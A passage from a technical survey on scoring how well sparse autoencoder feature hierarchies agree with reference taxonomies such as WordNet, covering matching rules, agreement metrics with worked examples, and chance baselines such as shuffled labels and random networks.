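Looking up a feature's name in WordNet is a further source of error, because one name can match several entries, as with the "pool" feature that Grandien and colleagues found. The number of features that receive a name also depends on the criteria for accepting one. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares features with a vocabulary of concepts. In one SAE, 4,081 features passed a similarity threshold, but only 216 also met the other conditions, such as being clearly closer to one concept than to the next best. If a language model supplies the names, agreement with the taxonomy can be partly circular, because the model was trained on text that reflects human categories. Names are most useful for drawing up a shortlist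 of entries, which the researcher can then check by extent.

### Rare, missing and shared matches

Rare entries are hard to match by either route. When Klotz and colleagues looked for birds with purple underparts, none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched features showed any. They attributed this to having very few examples in the data. Bad labels can also cause a poor match. Some birds with visibly striped breasts had no "striped" label, which lowered the measured precision of a correct feature.

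Other entries have no good feature. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAE features with 476 concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. In one SAE, 233 concepts (48.9%) had at least one feature with an F1 above 0.5, and they averaged more than eleven such features each (2,677 feature-concept pairs in total). The other 243 concepts had none. The same type of SAE on a much smaller protein model matched only 72 concepts.

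When no feature matches a taxonomy entry, a researcher can train a linear classifier for that entry on the model's activations, as Mencattini and colleagues do, to test whether the problem lies in the dictionary or the model. If a classifier for "bird" works well but no feature does, the information is in the activations but the dictionary has not isolated it. If the classifier also fails, the model may not represent the entry, or at least not linearly.

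One feature can also be the best match for several entries. Klotz and colleagues suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share a feature for yellow. The risk is greater for parents and children in a taxonomy, because they cover some of the same examples. If nearly all the animals in a test set are birds, the same feature will probably match both *animal* and *bird*, which makes the link between them untestable. Forbidding shared matches would match one of the entries to a worse feature, so it seems better to allow them and count the link as untestable.

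The best available match may still be poor. Zhang and colleagues matched first letters to features by two rules, choosing either the feature with the best F1 or the smallest feature that covers 70% of the concept. The two rules picked the same feature 63% of the time, and under either rule only 5% of the matches were close.

### Selecting on one set and scoring on another

Picking the best of thousands of features produces some good matches by luck. Suppose an entry applies to 5 of 200 photographs, and each of 16,000 features fires on 5 photographs at random. The chance that a given feature fires on at least three of the right ones, for an F1 of 0.6 or more, is about 1 in 13,000, so we would expect about 1.2 features to do this well by chance. On another 200 photographs, a lucky feature would most likely score zero. Lucky matches are most likely for rare entries, where a few coincidences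 are enough, and trying several thresholds or groups makes them more likely still.

The remedy is to choose the feature, threshold and group on one part of the data and compute F1 on another. *ESSI* holds out 20% of the images for each concept and keeps all patches of an image on the same side of the split. The equivalent for text is to split by document. *ESSI* uses the held-out images to choose the number of features, so anyone who copies this method needs a third set for the final score.

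Feature names should also be tested on held-out data. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a language model wrote a rule for 79% of a random sample of features, but only 26% of the sampled features had a rule that passed a held-out test.

### What to report

A reader needs to know the firing threshold, the matching rule, the largest group allowed, and the data used for selection. The share of entries left unmatched at a stated F1 cut-off is just as important, because a method could get an excellent agreement score by matching only ten easy entries. A cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, so it helps to report the full distribution of F1 values, ideally with rare and common entries separated. It also helps to report how many entries share a feature.

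The share of unmatched features is also worth reporting, though a high share is not necessarily a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues found that 89% of the features they examined in the Gemma dictionaries matched none of their labels for letters, prefixes or word forms, which is unsurprising because those labels are about spelling. *InterPLM* (2024) describes coherent features in a protein model that match no existing annotation, and uses a language model to interpret them.

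## Computing an agreement score

Once a researcher has matched features to taxonomy entries, the recovered hierarchy and the reference taxonomy are two graphs over the same entries, and an agreement score summarizes their differences as a number. There is no standard score for SAEs. Grandien and colleagues note that most comparisons with a known hierarchy have used small synthetic data sets, and their own scores don't need a reference taxonomy. Researchers who extract taxonomies from text have faced the same problem for much longer, and most of their scores can also be used for SAEs.

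### Direct links and ancestor pairs

SemEval, a series of public contests in language processing, ran a taxonomy task in 2015 and again in 2016. Teams received a list of terms from a field such as food or science and had to arrange them in a hierarchy. Bordea, Buitelaar and colleagues (2015), in *SemEval-2015 Task 17*, compared the direct links $E_S$ in each submission with the direct links $E_G$ in a reference taxonomy:

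$$P = \frac{|E_S \cap E_G|}{|E_S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|E_S \cap E_G|}{|E_G|}.$$

Precision is the share of recovered links that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of reference links that the method recovered. F1 combines them as before. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Taxonomy Induction* (2018) points out that precision, recall and F1 are equal when the two graphs have the same number of links. Two trees over the same entries always have the same number of links, so their score is the share of entries below the root that have the right parent.

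A direct-link score penalises links that are true but skip a level. In one of the SemEval organisers' examples, a link from *food* to *lemon* counts as an error because it skips *fruit*. The usual alternative replaces the links in both formulas with ancestor pairs, so *food* and *lemon* count as correct. *Learning Concept Taxonomies from Multi-modal Data* (2016) used the ancestor-pair score on three pieces of the ImageNet hierarchy. *SPARROW* (2026), which builds taxonomies with language models, reports both scores because only ancestor pairs are sensitive to an entry's position in the whole hierarchy.

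### A worked example

Take the organism tree as the reference, and suppose the recovered tree differs from it only in that *flower* hangs directly under *organism*.

- **Direct links.** Both trees have six, and five of them match. The recovered tree has a link from *organism* to *flower* where the reference has one from *plant* to *flower*. Precision and recall are both 5/6, and so F1 is 0.833.
- **Ancestor pairs.** The reference has ten and the recovered tree has nine, all of them correct. Precision is 9/9, recall is 9/10 and F1 is 0.947.
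- **Ancestor pairs without the root.** If we leave out the six pairs that involve *organism*, the reference has four pairs (animal–bird, animal–fish, plant–tree and plant–flower) and the recovered tree has the first three. Precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.857.

The direct-link score counts the misplaced flower as two errors, a missing link and a wrong one. The ancestor score counts only one error, the missing pair plant–flower, because a flower is still an organism. That is one of ten pairs if those involving the root are included, or one of four if they are excluded. The six root pairs are correct in any tree with *organism* at the top, so including them raises the score however the other nodes are arranged.

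Other mistakes separate the scores further:

| Recovered tree | Direct-link F1 | Ancestor F1 | Ancestor F1 without the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flower* directly under *organism* | 0.833 | 0.947 | 0.857 |
| *Flower* under *animal* | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| *Plant*, with its two children, under *animal* | 0.833 | 0.870 | 0.727 |
| Everything directly under *organism* | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0 |

Scoring only direct links gives the first three trees the same score, although calling a flower an animal is a much worse mistake than calling it merely an organism. Moving the whole plant branch is even worse, because *tree* and *flower* also gain a false ancestor.

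The last tree has no structure below the root, yet it scores 0.75 on ancestor pairs. Bordea and colleagues used this star-shaped tree as a baseline in 2015. Its direct links had an average precision of only 2% because the reference taxonomies were deep, but its precision on ancestor pairs would have been perfect. The share of ancestor pairs that involve the root is one divided by the average depth of the entries below it, so the root inflates scores most when the reference is shallow. It seems best to exclude the root from every comparison.

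In practice the two kinds of score can differ widely, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it is. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Taxonomy Induction* reports results for an older system, TAXI, in two domains. TAXI had an ancestor F1 of 42% and a direct-link F1 of 30% in one domain, and 51% and 35% in the other.

Pooling all the ancestor pairs also gives deep entries more weight. Animals are especially deep in WordNet, so they tend to dominate the score. One way to avoid this is to compute precision and recall separately for each entry, comparing its relatives (all its ancestors and descendants) in the two trees, and then average the results. In the worked example, *plant* keeps two of its three relatives and *flower* keeps one of its two, while the other five entries keep all of theirs. Average recall is therefore $(5 + 2/3 + 1/2)/7 = 0.88$, and precision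 is still 1.

### Cleaning up the graphs first

Redundant links lower direct-link precision, so they need to be removed before scoring. A method that looks for nested extents will link *organism* directly to *bird* as well as to *animal*. For a perfect organism tree, it would return all ten ancestor pairs as links, only six of which are direct, so direct-link precision would be 6/10. Removing every link that a longer path already implies restores precision to 1 and leaves ancestor scores unchanged.

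A feature hierarchy can also contain loops. If two features fire on nearly the same inputs, each can pass the threshold for being the other's parent, which makes each its own ancestor. The text-based methods had this problem too, and only 18 of the 45 taxonomies that teams submitted in 2015 were free of loops and other cycles. For SAEs, the simplest remedy is probably to merge such features into one entry.

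The score also depends on how we treat entries with no matching feature. Suppose the dictionary has no plant feature and the recovered hierarchy puts *tree* and *flower* directly under *organism*. Against the full reference, three of its five links are correct and it recovers three of the six reference links, for an F1 of 0.55. If we first remove *plant* from the reference and attach its children to *organism*, all five links match and F1 is 1. The second calculation is more informative as long as the researcher also reports that only six of the seven entries had a feature. A single F1 against the full reference doesn't distinguish a missing feature from a misplaced one. *SPARROW* separates the two by reporting another F1 for the entries themselves.

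Split features cause the opposite problem. If five features all match *bird* and all five sit under an animal feature, the hierarchy has recovered only one reference link. *End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar difficulty with hierarchies whose entries have free-text names. It defines a "fuzzy" score that accepts a link if both its ends are close enough in meaning to the ends of some reference link. Several links can then match the same reference link, so two quite different graphs can both score perfectly. The paper adds a continuous score to address this. With SAE features, merging all the features for an entry before scoring is easier.

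A more lenient rule accepts a recovered direct link whenever its two entries form an ancestor pair in the reference. *Unsupervised Sense-Aware Hypernymy Extraction* (2018) used a version of this rule on graphs with hundreds of thousands of entries. In the worked example, the rule gives a precision of 6/6. It suits dictionaries that skip intermediate levels such as *vertebrate*, since a link from *animal* to *bird* is still correct. But according to the paper, it can overcount correct links between entries that are far apart. The star-shaped tree would also have perfect precision again, so recall needs to be reported alongside precision.

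None of this helps if the reference is missing a correct link. For the second contest, *SemEval-2016 Task 13* (Bordea, Lefever and Buitelaar, 2016), annotators checked up to 100 links per system and domain that were not in the reference. They accepted from 0% to 81% of these links across the English results, and the 81% was for food links that WordNet lacked. Low precision could therefore mean that a method produces wrong links or that it finds correct ones missing from the reference, and you can only tell which by checking by hand. Checking by hand isn't entirely reliable either. When annotators in the 2015 contest judged whether links were correct, their Fleiss kappa was 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

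### Distances and groups

Computing link and ancestor scores requires knowing which feature stands for a concept such as *animal*, and sometimes this is unknown. For instance, if a researcher builds the hierarchy by clustering the features' decoder directions, only the bottom entries are features, and the branching points above them have no names. The researcher can still check whether the two trees place the same entries close together.

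Cophenetic correlation does this. The cophenetic distance between two entries is the height at which their branches join. Statisticians usually compare these distances with distances in the data from which they built the tree, but one can just as well compare two trees. If $s_{ij}$ is the distance between entries $i$ and $j$ in the recovered tree, and $g_{ij}$ is their distance in the reference, the score is the ordinary correlation over all pairs:

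$$c = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(s_{ij}-\bar s)(g_{ij}-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(s_{ij}-\bar s)^2\,\sum_{i<j}(g_{ij}-\bar g)^2}}.$$

The height of a branching point is the length of the longest path from it down to a bottom entry. In the organism tree, bird and fish join at height 1, as do tree and flower, and the other four pairs join at height 2. If *flower* moves up to *organism*, tree and flower also join at height 2. The correlation over the six pairs is then 0.63, which looks much worse than the ancestor F1 of 0.947 for the same mistake. If *flower* moves under *animal*, the correlation is 0.

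The score depends only on which entries are grouped together and how tightly, not on what the branching points mean. Moving the whole plant branch under *animal* therefore gives 0.63, the same as the much milder mistake. In a star-shaped tree all the distances are equal, so the correlation is undefined.

The score also depends on which distances and entries we compare. For the original mistake, the correlation is 0.63 if we use joining heights among the bottom four entries, but 0.87 if we count steps along the tree between all seven. A paper that reports "the correlation between tree distances" needs to specify which distances and entries it used. With joining heights, a hierarchy can also score quite well by getting the first division right and little else, because four of the six pairs in the reference join at the root.

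The SemEval contests used a related score, the cumulative Fowlkes–Mallows index. It cuts both trees at the same level, which turns each into a set of groups, and compares the groups. At cut $i$, let $a_i$ be the number of pairs of entries that are together in both trees, $b_i$ the number together only in the recovered tree and $c_i$ the number together only in the reference. Then

$$B_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{(a_i+b_i)(a_i+c_i)}}, \qquad B = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}(i+1)B_i}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}(i+1)},$$

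where $k$ is the depth of the deeper tree. Lower cuts have more weight. For the four bottom entries in the worked example, the cut at the top puts everything in one group, so $B_0 = 1$. One level down, both trees group bird with fish, but only the reference groups tree with flower, so $B_1 = 1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. The weighted average is 0.80.

The 2016 results show that this score and the direct-link score can disagree sharply. One baseline linked each term to longer terms that began or ended with it, such as *science* to *network science*. On terms about the environment, it had the highest direct-link F1 (0.30) but a Fowlkes–Mallows score of zero. Another system, QASSIT, had the second-lowest F1 (0.17) and the highest Fowlkes–Mallows score (0.43). The baseline had placed only 123 of the 261 terms, in 17 disconnected pieces, while QASSIT had put all of them in one connected graph. The baseline's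 links were more often right, but they barely formed a taxonomy. Someone checking whether an SAE's hierarchy is usable as a whole would probably prefer a result like QASSIT's.

### Scoring single features

Many studies take one feature at a time and determine where it belongs in the taxonomy, or how well it fits there, without building a recovered hierarchy.

The simplest agreement score is the F1 score from matching, averaged separately for each level of the taxonomy. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg computed this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, which they trained on two text-embedding models. They used reference taxonomies of word prefixes, cities and biological species, and scored each category by the held-out F1 of its best feature. Average F1 mostly rose with the number of features, and at every level it was highest in one of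 the two largest SAE sizes.

By scoring each level separately, Peng and colleagues found that the F1 for the prefix "a" fell at first as dictionaries grew, then rose again. An overall average would have hidden this dip. With 512 features, the best match for "a" fired on at least 88% of examples for each of the four two-letter prefixes they list. With 2,048, the best match fired on every "ah" example but only 24% of the "ab" ones, because other features covered the rest. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per input as the largest ones, so it may have more to do with sparsity than with dictionary size.

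High F1 at every level means that the dictionary has features for both the parent and the child, but a method may still fail to link them. Peng and colleagues looked for links separately, using features that fire together, and found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary, some of which form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

Another approach gives each feature a depth in the taxonomy. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes the 16 images that most strongly activate a feature, finds the lowest common ancestor of every pair in a taxonomy of species, and averages the depths of those ancestors. The study used a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first group of features has to reconstruct the input alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. This should push general features into the earlier groups. The researchers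 chose five group sizes to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the photographs. From the first group to the last, the average depths were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06.

They take this as a sign that the SAE's hierarchy can line up with the human one. The evidence is fairly weak, because the first group has only three features, one for each kingdom, and it comes out as more specific than the second. On this scale, a depth of 2 means that the images come from several classes within one phylum, so 3.33 is far too specific for a feature that covers a whole kingdom. The score may be partly at fault because it uses only each feature's top 16 images. A feature that fires on all animals might fire most strongly on songbirds, and would then look like a songbird feature. Sampling from all the images the feature fires on would avoid this.

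### The DINOv2 study

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between single features and the WordNet hierarchy. They studied DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. For each of its 40 layers, they trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the class token, a single vector that represents the whole image, using ImageNet photographs. They also trained a linear classifier at each layer to measure how much information the vector contained about the photograph's category.

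In the early layers, the class token held almost no information about the image. The classifiers failed, and the SAEs could reconstruct the vectors very accurately with very few active features. Both results changed in later layers as the class token gained information from the rest of the image. Olson and colleagues therefore looked for taxonomy features only at layers 24, 28, 32 and 36.

For each feature $k$, let $C_k$ be the set of ImageNet classes on which it fires. For each WordNet entry $h$, let $L(h)$ be the set of ImageNet classes at or below $h$. The lowest common hypernym of $C_k$ is the entry with the fewest classes that still contains all of $C_k$:

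$$h_k = \underset{h\,:\,C_k \subseteq L(h)}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;|L(h)|.$$

The study then gives each feature two scores:

$$\text{Height}_k = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_k} d(c, h_k)}{|C_k|}, \qquad \text{Coverage}_k = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}.$$

Here $d(c, h_k)$ is the number of steps from class $c$ up to $h_k$. Lowest common hypernym height is the average number of steps over the feature's classes and indicates how general the feature is. Ontological coverage is the share of the classes under $h_k$ on which the feature fires. Suppose the classes were the four bottom entries of the organism tree. A feature that fires on bird and fish has *animal* as its lowest common hypernym, with a height of 1 and a coverage of 2/2. One that fires on bird and tree has *organism*, with a height of 2 and a coverage of 2/4.

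At layer 24, most features fired either on a single class or on several unrelated ones. Olson and colleagues single out one exception, which fired on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119. Since 7/0.119 is about 59, its lowest common hypernym must have 59 classes below it, which is the number of bird classes in the ImageNet contest. The feature therefore fired on only a small share of the bird classes. Later layers had more features with high coverage. At layer 36, 90 features fired on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1.0, including features for sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The researchers also made heat maps of the parts of each photograph that contributed to the whale feature's activation, and these concentrated on the animals rather than the sea.

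Ninety features that each pick out a complete WordNet category are hard to dismiss, but the scores have several weaknesses.

Coverage drops sharply if a feature fires on one stray class. If a feature fires on all 59 birds and also on one kind of chair, the lowest entry above both birds and chairs contains nearly all of the 1,000 classes. Coverage then falls from 1 to about 0.06, even though 59 of the feature's 60 classes are birds. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this. A better score would come from computing precision and recall for every entry $h$, using $|C_k \cap L(h)|$ as the overlap, and keeping the entry with the best F1. That entry could leave out a few of the feature's classes. In this example it is *bird*, with a precision of 59/60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.99.

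At the other extreme, a feature that fires on a single class automatically gets a coverage of 1. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this too, so they count only multi-class features among the 90. Small categories are nearly as easy to cover. The contest has only two whale classes, the orca and the grey whale, so a feature that fires on just those two covers whales completely. It would help to know how many of the 90 features cover categories with, say, ten or more classes.

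Olson and colleagues also don't say how many photographs of a class, such as *orca*, must activate a feature before the class is added to $C_k$. If one is enough, a feature could have perfect coverage of whales while missing nearly every photograph of them, and one unusual photograph could add an unrelated class to $C_k$.

The study gives no chance baseline, so we can't tell how many of the 90 would turn up in an SAE with no real taxonomy features. It also doesn't report how many features were active at each layer. Few features fire in the early layers, so some of the rise in high-coverage features may just reflect more features being active. It would be fairer to compare the share of active multi-class features that have high coverage.

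The paper's discussion describes early layers as "showing stronger alignment" with the hierarchy, which contradicts its results. The early class tokens held almost no information about the image, and high-coverage features became more common in later layers. The description is probably a slip, so the results are safer to cite.

Even with these problems fixed, coverage would only score features one at a time. A whale feature and a mammal feature could both have perfect coverage, and absorption could still hide the link between them.

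### Which score for which question

Ancestor pairs are the best default for comparing a recovered hierarchy with WordNet. Preparing WordNet changes which links are direct, and it would be odd to penalise an SAE for lacking a feature for *chordate*. Ancestor pairs also suit monitoring, where it doesn't matter how many levels separate a general deception feature from the specific kinds below it. Recall matters most there, because a missing pair means the general feature might not catch that kind of deception.

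Direct links are better if the exact parent matters. Someone who plans to steer a model by adjusting a feature and its immediate children needs to know that those children are correct. Direct links are also better for comparing two methods that both get the broad divisions right and differ only in the details.

Of the options here, only cophenetic correlation and the Fowlkes–Mallows index work for a tree whose branching points have no names. The Fowlkes–Mallows index gives more weight to the lower levels, so it is the better choice if those levels matter.

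Held-out F1 at each taxonomy level is enough to show whether a dictionary has features for general categories as well as narrow ones, without recovering a hierarchy. Coverage is useful for finding candidate features in a large dictionary, but the best-fitting taxonomy entry is a more reliable guide to what they represent.

A researcher who reports only one agreement score should probably choose ancestor F1, computed without the root, and report it along with its precision and recall and the share of entries that had a matching feature.

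## Baselines that show how much agreement comes for free

A recovered hierarchy whose only error is placing *flower* directly under *organism* has an ancestor F1 of 0.947. Whether that is a good score depends on what a meaningless hierarchy would get. A baseline, or control, estimates this by destroying one kind of information, such as which label belongs where, and recomputing the score. Each baseline leaves other information intact, so a score that beats one baseline can still be due largely to something trivial that the baseline preserved.

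### Shuffled labels

The cheapest control keeps the shape of the recovered tree and its root, and deals out the other labels at random. In the organism example there are six labels to shuffle. They form 30 ordered pairs, and 4 of these are ancestor pairs in the reference. The recovered tree has three pairs that don't involve the root, so a shuffled version gets 3 × 4/30 = 0.4 of them right on average. The six pairs that involve *organism* stay correct however the labels fall. The recovered tree has nine ancestor pairs in all and the reference has ten, so the expected scores are

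$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times (6 + 0.4)}{9 + 10} = 0.67, \qquad F_1^{\text{without root}} = \frac{2 \times 0.4}{3 + 4} = 0.11.$$

A score of 0.947 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a random labelling gets 0.67. Without the root, the recovered tree scores 0.857 against a chance level of 0.11. One can also rescale the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$F_{\text{adj}} = \frac{F_1 - F_{\text{chance}}}{1 - F_{\text{chance}}}.$$

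The adjusted score is 0.84 with or without the root, so the rescaling removes the root's contribution. The star-shaped tree gets an adjusted score of 0, because shuffling its labels changes nothing and its chance level therefore equals its ancestor F1 of 0.75.

The average score of random labellings isn't a sufficient baseline, because a small taxonomy can score well by luck. There are 360 distinct ways to place the six labels on the recovered tree, and 4 of them get all three non-root pairs right. A random placement therefore gets all three right with probability 0.011, and at least two right with probability 0.056. Larger taxonomies have too many labellings to list, so researchers draw several hundred at random and count how many score at least as well as the real one.

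Shuffling all the labels is a weak control, however, because a method can beat it just by putting features that fire often above features that fire rarely. General concepts cover more inputs than specific ones, so this ordering tends to place *animal* and *plant* in the upper positions, even if the method has no information that birds are animals. A stricter version leaves *animal* and *plant* where they are and shuffles only the four labels below them. The chance level without the root then rises from 0.11 to 0.43, and the probability of getting all three pairs right rises to one in six, so seven entries are too few to pass this version convincingly.

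The strictness of a shuffle can change the conclusion. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tests, among other things, whether genes that regulate one another lie close together inside models trained on biological data. One control shuffles the regulatory labels among all pairs of genes. A stricter one shuffles them only among pairs with similar co-expression (how strongly two genes' activity rises and falls together) and similar numbers of links. Many results that looked convincing under the weaker controls disappeared under the stricter ones.

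### Frequency, family size and random subsets

Word frequency alone can make a set of vectors look like a tree. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) trained two standard kinds of word vectors on a shuffled corpus, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. On a measure of tree-likeness, these vectors showed 122% and 110% of the effect found in vectors trained on the unshuffled text. The comparison used one corpus and three shuffles, but it is a good reason not to treat tree-likeness as evidence of a taxonomy.

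The equivalent control for a hierarchy of SAE features tests each link separately. For a link from an animal feature to a bird feature, we replace the parent with a random feature that fires about as often and check whether the link still passes the co-firing threshold. If replacement parents pass nearly as often as real ones, firing frequency explains most of the links. Drawing the replacement from all features makes the test easier to pass, because most features fire too rarely to plausibly be a parent. Neither version can establish that the two features in an individual link are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues show a supposed parent that was active on 98% of its child's inputs, although the two features represented unrelated concepts.

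*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used frequency-matched control features to test what single features do. The study labelled each feature, taken from small language models, with the next word most over-represented where it fired. It then removed the feature's contribution and checked whether predictions of that word suffered more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the 405 features tested, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels. So the labels contained information that firing frequency and strength don't explain, but more than half of the features failed the test. Low sensitivity probably isn't the main reason, because in the two set-ups where the researchers could validate the test, it detected 90% of directions chosen to have the effect but supported only 40% of the features.

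Family size alone can also produce agreement. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a sparsity threshold above which an SAE should use one shared feature for a WordNet family (a parent and its children) rather than a separate feature for each child. To test this on SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M, they first measured the share of a family's examples that had the same strongest feature. But if each of $K$ children has its own strongest feature, this share is already $1/K$, which is 0.25 for a family of four and 0.10 for a family of ten. The predicted threshold, proportional to $K/(K-1)$, is also higher for small families. The share and the threshold had a correlation of +0.41, although the theory predicted a negative one, and controlling for family size reduced it to +0.14.

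Zhang, Yuan and colleagues reported that the measure they had preregistered failed. They then developed another, based on how closely the decoder directions match the family's shared direction rather than its children's, and fixed it before testing it on new families. Controlling for family size, the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. As a baseline, they built fake families by replacing the real children with children from other families, keeping the family size the same where possible. None of 500 draws did as well as the real families ($p = 0.002$, the lowest value that 500 draws allow). A different measure at layer 11 did no better than the fake families ($p = 0.108$), which shows that the control can reject a measure. The researchers acknowledge that the fake families aren't matched to the real ones for word frequency or depth in WordNet.

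Comparisons of extents need a random-subset control, in which a random part of the parent replaces the child. Suppose a test set has 400 photographs of animals, 100 of which show birds, and the dictionary has a perfect animal feature but no bird feature. The animal feature gets an F1 of 0.40 for *bird*, with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. It gets the same F1 for any 100 animals picked at random. A best match of 0.45 for *bird* would therefore be very weak evidence of a bird feature. Nesting is also guaranteed here, since any subset of the animals lies inside the animal feature's extent. The same is true of nested spelling concepts, such as "starts with st" within "starts with s".

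Every shuffled or random baseline has to go through the same selection as the real data. If a researcher picks the best of 16,000 features for *bird*, the baseline is the score of the best of 16,000 features for a random set of photographs, not a typical feature's score. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this by comparing the highest observed value with the highest values under many random labellings.

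### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Shuffling labels can show that a match is better than chance, but not that the network learned anything. Text has a lot of structure of its own, and an SAE might find it in the activations of a network that never learned to use it. The natural control is to train the SAE on activations from a network with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared ordinary trained models with several others:

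- the same models as they were before training began
- trained models with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- models randomised in the same way except for the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- trained models that received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred

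For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and judged from each description which highlighted tokens really activated the feature. The scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. Scores for the models that received fresh noise were close to chance.

The result for fresh noise suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still turns "owl" into a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on the word, and such a feature is easy to describe and check. Heap and colleagues found that features from the randomised networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features fired on more distinct tokens in later layers. They allow that SAEs may find more in a trained network, but conclude that these scores often don't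 reflect it.

They didn't test hierarchies, so we don't know how well a dictionary from an untrained network would match WordNet. We expect it to do well on bottom-level entries with a single common name and badly on *animal*, which covers words with no spelling in common. Keeping the trained embeddings would make the baseline harder to beat, since embeddings already place related words near each other. Both baselines are worth running, because beating the fully random network shows that training mattered, and beating the one with trained embeddings shows that the layers after the embeddings added something.

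Another approach keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this mainly with Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one baseline, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values while everything else trains. In another, the encoder directions are frozen, so training can adjust only each feature's threshold and contribution to the reconstruction. The "soft-frozen" baseline lets the decoder directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

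| Test | Fully trained SAE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a labelled concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These gaps are smaller than most people would have guessed, though the comparison slightly favors the baselines because each row uses whichever baseline did best on that test (the frozen decoder in the second row, the soft-frozen decoder in the third). The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point. Across three layers from two models, with several baselines at each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and 20 of 30 on changing facts.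 So training the dictionary does help, but a good score on these tests is poor evidence that it helped much.

The middle row is the most relevant to taxonomies, because it resembles matching *bird* to its best feature. Korznikov and colleagues think the high baseline comes partly from the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with any concept. If a researcher built the hierarchy by linking features that fire together, the frozen encoder is the right comparison, because it randomises the directions that determine when features fire. The frozen decoder is the right comparison if the researcher clustered decoder directions instead.

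Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment on how a language model predicts the recipient in an unfinished sentence such as "John gave a drink to". Dictionaries with frozen decoders were markedly worse than fully trained ones at controlling this behaviour through a few features. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a test closer to our subject, using SAE features to match entries across biomedical ontologies. The trained SAE beat a random dictionary of the same width by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank (which is 1 if the right entry always comes first), and the random dictionary did worse than the raw activations. The random dictionary wasn't a perfectly matched baseline, since 11% of its features never fired on the calibration sample.

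### The dispute over perpendicular parents

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) used WordNet to look for a geometric sign of hierarchy in the vectors that a model uses to score its output words. This is the best-known use of WordNet to study how a language model organises concepts, though it doesn't involve SAEs. The argument over whether they found such a sign is a useful case study because it was almost entirely about baselines.

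Their theory starts from what a vector for *animal* ought to do. Adding it to the model's internal state should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. If such vectors exist, and $\ell_w$ is the vector for concept $w$, they prove that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}).$$

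They first "whiten" the output vectors $\gamma(y)$, which means centring and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]).$$

The words for *animal* are those at or below that entry in WordNet, including plurals and capitalised forms. To estimate $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, Park and colleagues looked for a direction along which these words' vectors have a large average and little spread. They kept every entry with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which gave 593 nouns and 364 verbs. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

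The vectors generalised to new words. When Park and colleagues estimated a concept's vector from 70% of its words, the other 30% lay about as far along the vector as expected, and random words lay near zero. Adding the vector for "animal rather than plant" shifted the model's preference for animal words over plant words by 5.1 on a log scale. It shifted the preference for reptiles over mammals by only −0.06 on average, though individual word pairs did move (the standard deviation was 1.2). Across the WordNet nouns, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0, as the theory predicts.

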